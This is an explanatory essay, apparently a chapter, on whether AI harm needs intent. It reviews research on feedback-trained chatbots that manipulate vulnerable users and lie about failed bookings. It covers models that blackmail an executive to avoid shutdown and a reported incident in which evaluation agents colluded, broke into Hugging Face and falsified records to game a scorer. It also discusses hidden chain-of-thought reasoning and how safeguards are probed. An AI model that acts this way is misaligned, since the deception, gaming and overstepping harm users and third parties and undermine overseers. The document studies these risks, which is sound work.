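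## What do language models show about harm that is not the goal?

Unlike a program that ranks posts, a language model can describe what another hour awake will do to Ann. Many recent models also write out a plan before they act, in text called a chain of thought. The objection that a program has no concept of harm is therefore weak for these systems. Someone who holds it might argue instead that a system able to foresee harm will avoid it unless a person has given it a harmful goal. Since 2024, researchers have tested that idea by giving language models harmless goals and recording how the models pursue them.

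### Training for approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a company can train its model on those marks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such training. They began with a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. In each round the model talked with many of these simulated users, and training then made it more likely to give the kinds of answer they had approved of.

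The conversations covered four situations. Some users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, as if to a therapist, and wanted encouragement. Others asked the chatbot to book a trip, but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Others were undecided about doing something risky for the first time, such as smoking. The rest asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

The model gave almost no harmful answers before this training, apart from some of its advice to undecided users. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. When undecided users asked for advice about doing something risky, it also left out the dangers, and more of them went on to do it.

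In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with only a few vulnerable users. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their bad habits and gave the others proper advice. It did so even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible. Much the same happens in the invented feed when few users are susceptible and the planner can tell who they are.

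Whether a harm was a means to approval or a side effect depends on what earned the approval. Users who wanted a booking approved because they falsely believed they had one, so deceiving them was a means, while a missed flight would be a side effect. Users who were undecided about doing something risky gave higher ratings after doing it and enjoying it, so getting them to do it was also a means. Any later damage to their health was a side effect because it did not raise the score. The therapy conversations ended after one answer, so whatever the user did next was also a side effect.

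Real users might not reward such answers the way simulated users did. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup with undecided users is unrealistic, but argue that a small vulnerable minority is enough for the problem to arise. They found similar behaviour in larger models. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps because they thought longer planning might make manipulation worse, but the training was unstable and harm did not increase much.

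Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe conduct had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language often detected no change, so a company that relied on them could release such a model without noticing the harm.

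In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people. In a post on 2 May, the company wrote that the new version had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

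OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for flattery and went ahead. By its own account, training favoured flattery because it won approval, and any harm to users was an unwanted side effect. Such harm was foreseeable, since Williams and colleagues had described the mechanism five months earlier.

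### Competing for an audience

A company that sells advertising copy would train its model on sales instead of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama and Qwen, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, read two versions of a message and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, and one version of the training also used the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

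The table gives the results of training with comments. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages flagged as false, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
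| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False content increased in every case except Llama's social media posts, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased, as did populist rhetoric, which not everyone would count as a harm.

The study's abstract makes the increase in harm look larger relative to the gain in performance. It reports a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation, which was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run that produced the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

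Lying can't explain most of the models' wins. Even if all of Qwen's flagged posts won their contests, its other posts must have won about 55% of theirs. Llama's posts became more engaging while fewer of them were false. Most of the gain therefore came from other improvements in persuasion, and much of the extra falsehood was probably a side effect, as El and Zou describe it. An individual false claim can still be a means to a sale, for example when a customer buys a camera because of a feature the model made up.

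The audience in these experiments was simulated, but the persuasion also worked on people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

### Harm from ordinary requests

Agents can do damage more directly than chatbots because they act on a computer instead of only writing to someone. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that open programs, edit files and change settings for a user. The researchers looked for harm that followed from an innocent request, with no attacker involved.

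The study focused on cases in which an agent works deliberately towards a harmful result because it has misread what the user wants. In one, a user asked for an account with restricted access, and the agent changed the login settings for the whole computer, which made every account easier to break into. The study separates these cases from plain mistakes that better skills would probably prevent, such as when an agent means to click "Save" and hits "Delete".

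Such cases are rare in ordinary use, so the researchers built a program to search for them. For each of 66 everyday tasks, a language model suggested a harm that could plausibly occur. The model then reworded the request slightly to make that harm more likely, without asking for it. Other models checked that the new wording was realistic and innocent. An agent then attempted the task. If no harm followed, the program used the record of the attempt to try another wording, up to ten times.

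With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the AI company Anthropic, the search produced harm from 72.5% of the starting points that involved the operating system and 60.8% of those that involved several applications. About one in ten starting points led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical. The rates for OpenAI's Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%. For Claude 4.5 Opus, which is more capable than Haiku, both rates were about 85% or higher, though the sample was smaller.

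These figures measure how often a persistent search can find a wording that leads to harm, not how likely an agent is to cause harm in ordinary use. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five attempts with the original wording. The automatic judge also made errors, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harms they checked. But the wordings caused harm with more than one model. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed wordings to seven agents, three times each, between 35% and 54% caused harm at least once, depending on the agent.

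The agent in the login example intended, in the strict sense, to change the settings, because it treated the change as part of the job. The weaker security was a side effect, which the agent did not foresee unless it had represented the danger. Jones and colleagues found that vague requests to tidy up often led agents to delete too much. James Lewis would have a point in calling these instructions badly written, but nobody can list everything they don't want an assistant to delete, and a human assistant would usually ask first.

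### Models that named the harm

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models would take actions they had recognised as harmful. It gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals at fictional companies and let them read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that afternoon.

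Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then chose it as the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. Instructions not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. In a related scenario, models leaked secrets to a competitor when their firm dropped the goal it had given them. They rarely or never did so when the firm kept the goal and did not threaten to replace them.

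The model used harm as a means here, since the threat works only because exposure would hurt the executive, and the model had no other use for his secret. This is also the clearest example so far of a system that represents an effect as bad for someone and gives something else more weight. Anthropic concluded that the conduct emerged "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". That wording is itself controversial, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses passages from Anthropic's post as test material.

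Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The emails contain a secret, a deadline and a victim who can cancel the shutdown, and they leave the model few other ways to prevent it. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply continue the plot. Anthropic described the scenarios as artificial and knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They warned that the scheming research relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and unnecessarily described behaviour in mental terms.

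Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real. These results suggest that the model was not, as some critics had suspected, playing along with an obvious game, and the artificial setting may even have made it behave better. But the model may have stated that the situation was real without having concluded that it was.

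Anthropic contrived its experiment, much as a car maker stages a crash to find a weakness before a customer does. A crash test shows what can break, but not how many drivers will crash. Similarly, the experiment refutes the claim that a model with a harmless goal will always refrain from harm that it recognises, but it doesn't estimate how often a model would cause such harm in a real office.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

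An unscripted case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

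About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents gained control of some of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did about 95% of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without some of its usual safeguards, did the rest.

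Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Each agent had instructions to exploit one particular flaw, which could not work in an impossible task.

The agents had soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But in their messages, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation partly reconciles the two accounts by listing looking for solutions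 among the less common reasons that agents gave for joining.

The agents had inferred from a research paper that OpenAI's scorer would read the record, and they broke into Hugging Face to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer never read the record, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. If they had understood their situation better, they might have done less harm to Hugging Face, though they would still have cheated.

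The agents understood better what they were doing to Hugging Face. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read, they discussed cheating openly and recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it anyway. At least one described the activity as malicious and stayed out.

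Some agents agreed to end their own runs early, or to risk failing their tasks, so that others could learn more about the scorer. This differs from the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but it is compatible with Russell's argument, because many of these agents had concluded that they were certain to fail and so had little to lose.

OpenAI didn't intend the agents' actions, which it calls "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". But for the agents the break-in was a means, because they needed to get into Hugging Face to look for information there. The harm to the company, such as exposed data and repair costs, was a side effect, since the plan would have worked just as well if Hugging Face had lost nothing. A Hugging Face employee made a similar distinction when he told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

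OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Training had therefore made the model prone to cheating before the July test began. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers.

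The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report, though they say the text notes any important removal. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse them. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

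None of these cases involves malice. The closest example is an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training data contained nothing about hurting people, but about 20% of the trained model's answers to a few selected questions were hostile or dangerous, including some that recommended enslaving humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Narrow training can evidently make a model talk of wanting harm for its own sake, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would carry out a plan to cause harm.

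### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of what investigators have concluded about these models' aims comes from the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. This reasoning is more text from the same model, and it can leave out what produced the answer. Investigators who read it therefore don't observe the model's aims directly, just as judges can't see inside a defendant's head.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to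 reason in writing. When a hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

Written reasoning can also make a motive look better than it is. Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write down its reasoning before it answered. The model rarely stated a harmful aim outright. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find good reasons for what they already mean to do. They had not trained the model on written reasoning, so training on the answers was enough to distort the reasoning.

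The researchers gave the model the same user twice, once with notes describing a gullible person and once with notes describing an independent one, and it treated the two differently. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation because it shows that the user's vulnerability affected the answer, regardless of the stated reasoning. It doesn't show that the model represented the encouragement as manipulation, so the harm in the therapy case could still be either a foreseen or an unforeseen side effect.

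Similar comparisons support some of the other readings. In Anthropic's scenarios, models rarely leaked secrets when nothing threatened them or their goals, which suggests that the models leaked them to protect themselves or their goals. In the Hugging Face case, agents with impossible tasks dominated the message board. Under Ward and colleagues' test of intent, we would expect agents that could pass honestly to take less part, because they had less need to fool the scorer. The comparison is imperfect because agents with hard tasks also ran for longer and had more time to find the others. But the agent that had organised much of the cheating lost interest in Hugging Face once searches there found no link to its task, as we would expect if the break-in was only a means of completing that task.

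Written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model can easily invent a justification for an answer it would have given anyway, but has more trouble hiding a plan it must work out step by step. The Hugging Face attack took days of planning by many agents, so its transcripts are probably better evidence than a few sentences written before a blackmail email. The agents also had little reason to present the attack in a good light. They worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning.

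Jones and colleagues used the written reasoning of computer-use agents to separate deliberate harm from mistakes, though they call it an imperfect proxy. If an agent writes that it will change the settings for every account and then does so, it probably did not misclick. The reasoning is weaker evidence about whether the agent recognised the danger, because the agent may have noticed it without writing it down. Operator produced no written reasoning, so the researchers had only its actions and what appeared on the screen.

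Companies can also destroy this evidence by training on it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it was going to. When they penalised the model for writing this, it still cheated in many cases but stopped mentioning it.

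## What does intent add to a risk once the capability is there?

If companies can accidentally train a model to stop writing about its aims, it matters how much safety depends on knowing them. Military analysts have long treated an opponent's intent as half of the problem. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their usual rule to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, an American political scientist. His version was:

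threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, suggested that states transfer their weapons to the United Nations. In his formula, a perceived threat disappears if either capability or intent falls to zero. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the Soviet Union collapsed, not because anyone took its weapons away.

Those weapons could still start a war by accident. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. They took it for a possible missile, and officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could order a nuclear strike. Neither side wanted a war, so multiplying capability by actual intent would give a danger of zero. This is no criticism of Singer, who was describing how threatened a government feels.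 But anyone who uses his formula to estimate danger will leave out accidents, and a sum works better than a product:

expected harm = (chance of an accident × damage) + (chance of an attempt × chance of success × damage)

Without intent, there is no risk of deliberate harm, but the risk of unintended harm is unchanged. Capability increases both risks, because a powerful system can do more damage when it goes wrong and is more likely to succeed when it tries to cause harm.

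### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. It groups the risks into four areas.

| Area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
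| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives answers that convince its human checkers, but it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | It runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

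The researchers chose these areas because each calls for different precautions. A single incident can belong to several areas. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself outside the company.

"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. A system knows about a cause of harm if it could in principle predict that cause, even if it can't put it into words, so the cause must be present in the system or its training. A chatbot that tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. But a program that rejects more loan applications from a minority group is misaligned if something inside it lowers that group's scores. By this definition, the American hospital program that gave Black patients lower scores was also misaligned, because the fault was in what its engineers had trained it to predict, though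 few people would say that the program intended anything.

Shah and colleagues name "The AI is an adversary" as the main driver of misalignment, a description that fits a scheming machine much better than a biased loan program. They distinguish systems with short-term goals, whose faults are easier to find and correct, from those with long-term goals, which could do severe harm. Still, much of the harm people call unintended counts as misalignment in their scheme, including many cases in which a feed changes its users because its objective rewards the change. Their reassuring claim about mistakes does not cover these cases.

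Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. Safety engineering already prevents most disasters from human error, and should work about as well for AI errors. Defences built against attackers should also stop accidents. They allow two main exceptions. An AI doing new research might invent something destructive without realising it. For example, it might have developed "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules, if scientists had not already warned of the danger. Armies might also use unreliable systems where the stakes are extreme, because they fear falling behind their rivals.

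### Three safeguards and an opponent

Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 1 dangerous case in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same case is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A company that faces a thousand dangerous cases a year would expect one accident every thousand years.

An opponent can choose which cases the safeguards face. If one kind of case in a million gets past all three safeguards, an opponent who knows which kind it is can use it every time. Finding it may take far fewer than a million tries. A three-dial lock with 100 positions on each dial has a million combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 300 tries. Likewise, an opponent who can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt can work on the safeguards one at a time.

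Deliberately looking for harm can make it much more likely. Jones and colleagues searched for harmful wordings of tasks that had caused no harm in ordinary attempts, and with Anthropic's Haiku model they usually found one.

The one-in-a-million figure is also too low for many accidents, because safeguards often fail together. If a power cut disables all three safeguards in 1 dangerous case in 1,000, the chance of an accident rises to about 1 in 1,000. Checks failed together in a similar way at Starbucks in South Korea, where several people approved a slogan without opening the attachment. Even with independent safeguards, an AI service that met a million dangerous cases a day would have about one accident a day.

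An opponent also keeps trying. If a bank's checks stop 99% of bad payments and a clerk accidentally creates three a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 3%. For a fraudster who makes 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Unlike the clerk, the fraudster also has a reason to look for another fault after the bank fixes the first.

Intent can also lead to concealment. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful AI agent to the account that runs it. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a support message, and the company that hosts the model searches its logs for the phrase. This is enough if the owner meant no harm and isn't hiding. A malicious owner could have another program reword everything before the model sees it. The investigator must then put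 the signal into the meaning of the text, where removing it would stop the agent from doing its job.

Shah and colleagues worry most about a system that pursues a long-term goal it knows its developers don't share, and hides this by behaving well in tests so that they don't correct it. The researchers think future systems will very probably be able to plan this way, and that training is likely to reward some misaligned goal. They are least sure whether training would produce an undesirable long-term goal; they rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In 2025 they had not yet seen an example.

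Russell's coffee robot has no malice, yet it would be as persistent as a robot that hated people. But if the harm is only a side effect, and a safeguard prevents it without obstructing the robot's goal, the robot has no reason to resist the safeguard. So an engineer needs to know whether a safeguard obstructs the system's goal, which is a narrower question than whether the system means well.

Selection can also get past safeguards without anyone intending it. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because very few bacteria can resist them all. If a patient takes the drugs one after another, the bacteria that survive each drug multiply, and the infection can become resistant to all of them. Training and product tests select among programs in a similar way, so a company that keeps whatever passes its checks may end up with a program that evades them.

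### Harm that nobody corrects

Slow harm is a stronger argument against Google DeepMind's ranking than sudden accidents are. Victims of an attack have an enemy and a reason to act quickly, but people may tolerate harm for decades if it is gradual, affects many people slightly and makes money for someone.

Leaded petrol is a good example of harm done without intent. Companies began selling it in 1923, and the last country to stop was Algeria, in 2021. The lead prevented engines from knocking, but it also damaged children's brains, a side effect that helped nobody. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. No individual could notice the loss, and the companies that sold the additive had a strong incentive to dispute it.

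Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. Only two of their six types, weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states, require anyone to want to do harm. The other four are:

- many systems interact and nobody in particular is responsible
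- a technology has a much bigger effect than its makers expected
- a technology has a worse effect than its makers expected
- its makers don't care enough about the harm to stop it

They illustrate these four types with invented stories. In one, an email assistant suggests replies and explains why each is a good idea. It learns from which suggestions people send, and people send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone. Over several years its users become anxious and distrustful, although the company never wanted this and didn't measure it.

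In the story about indifference, automatic product tests lead a company's software to gain users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off any change to a profitable strategy. Outside auditors can't understand the software well enough to prove anything, so the company carries on. This can happen without any intent in the software, as long as the managers have a reason not to look too closely. These stories are not evidence, but the commercial pressure they describe is real. Facebook chose a weaker filter for "bad for the world" posts after the first version reduced visits.

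Incident records are also evidence against treating capability as a good guide to danger. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) analysed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six categories of harm, which she then checked against another 200 cases chosen at random. Three of the categories involve intent: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures by the people supervising it, and harm from using a system in the wrong setting even though it works as designed.

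Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. She bases this on the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. In one, antisemitic groups labelled photographs of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search ranked them at the top for that phrase. The groups intended harm, but the program only matched words on web pages with words in a search.

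The database has limits, which Hoffmann describes. It depends on news reports, so it favours events that attract attention, and it leaves out harms that build up without a single incident. When she couldn't tell whether someone had meant to cause harm, she generally assumed they hadn't. Simple systems have also been in use for longer and in more places, which could weaken the correlation even if a capable system is more dangerous than a simple one in the same job. Past incidents also provide little evidence about a disaster that no system has yet been able to cause.

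*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could do serious harm slowly, by making institutions less dependent on people. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people. People might keep the right to vote but lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in another. This could happen without any machine seizing power, because each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible to the person who makes it.

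One reply is that people would have time to act. Shah and colleagues define structural risks partly by their slowness, which in principle leaves plenty of time to counteract them. They add that better methods of aligning AI would make it easier to carry out whatever solution people chose. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, the advisers could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise to resist the loss.

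This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people who see a problem will agree to fix it. A firm that refuses to automate may go bankrupt even if its owner and its AI adviser both understand the danger. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more generally that individually aligned systems can form harmful groups. Whether slow loss of influence is as dangerous as a hostile machine depends mostly on how well governments can coordinate, which tests of AI systems cannot determine.

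### Measuring capability and propensity

Developers test what a system can do separately from what it tends to do. In a capability evaluation, researchers first work out which abilities a person or machine would need to cause a particular disaster. They then give the model harmless tasks that require similar skills. If it does badly despite their best efforts to help it succeed, the company can make what Shah and colleagues call an "inability" argument, that the system can't cause this harm and so needs no special safeguards against it.

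The argument that a model is incapable of serious harm doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it covers misuse by a criminal as well as a scheming machine. In Singer's formula, it sets capability to zero. But it holds only until a better model or method arrives. A model that fails a test may also be capable of the task if the researchers gave it poor instructions or tools. And the argument covers only the harms that researchers thought to test for, so it is little help against slow social effects.

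A propensity test instead gives the model an opportunity to misbehave and counts how often it does. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios were tests of this kind. Researchers need to know how the model behaves in rare situations as well as usual ones, which takes a very large number of trials. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million similar runs a day would have about 3,000 incidents a day.

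The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, discusses evidence about both capability and propensity. It recommends using several methods together, including "capability evaluations to assess potentially dangerous behaviours", as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It is less encouraging about propensity. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report found that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

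Such a model could pass a propensity test and misbehave later. It could also fail a capability test on purpose, so the inability argument assumes that the model is trying. Researchers can partly check this by training the model on similar tasks or rewarding success. A weak model is unlikely to fool them, but they have more reason to worry as models get better at planning and recognising tests.

### Steady pursuit or incoherence?

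The case for treating a misaligned system as an opponent assumes that it will pursue the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test a different possibility, that capable models will often fail by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They give the same model the same task many times and divide its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

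Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a room should be at 20 degrees. One faulty thermostat always sets it to 22, and another sets it to 18 or 22 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first thermostat's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

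The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer reasoning might reflect a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were again much more incoherent, though about as accurate as the others.

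As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They infer that research on badly specified objectives has become relatively more important.

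The difference between bias and variance matters for safeguards. Suppose three copies of a model check each other's work, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are random, all three will be wrong together about once in a million cases. If their errors come from the same bias, they will fail on the same cases, and checking won't catch the errors. Combining several attempts did reduce incoherence in the study. That helps with an exam question, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

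A model can become more incoherent without becoming worse or less purposeful overall. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 4 is variance, and a large one has an error of 2, of which 1.2 is variance. The large model is more incoherent, because variance makes up 60% of its error against 40% for the small one, but it has less bias and less variance.

The measure can also make rare deliberate acts look random. If blackmail counts as 1 and no blackmail, the right result, counts as 0, a model that blackmails someone in a proportion p of runs has an average squared error of p. Of this, p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so its incoherence is 1 − p. Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs in Anthropic's best-known scenario, would score only 0.04. A model that did so in 1% of runs would score 0.99, even if it planned each threat just as carefully. Hägele and colleagues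 did not apply their measure to blackmail, and this example does not challenge their results on exam questions. But a model that is inconsistent across runs may still behave like an opponent within a single run.

The models in the study date from 2025, and later agents have kept up complicated plans for longer, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Unpredictable failures also remain. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's experts found that no combination of current methods eliminates them, and that agents could make them harder to stop in time. Developers therefore have to prepare for both kinds of failure.

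It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind has occurred. Großmann argues that nobody can infer misalignment from a harmful outcome alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Developers who don't state their intentions beforehand can also call almost any bad result "unintended" later. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have done what its makers wanted by the standards of the time, and later harm from language models would not change that.

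He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. Outcomes are still evidence, especially when researchers repeat a task under different conditions and see what changes. But they need to set the standard for judging those outcomes in advance. The Hugging Face case had such a standard because OpenAI had told its agents what to attack, and many of them recognised that the break-in was outside their task. A feed that makes its users unhappy is harder to judge if the company designed it only to increase watch time and never recorded which effects on users it would not accept.
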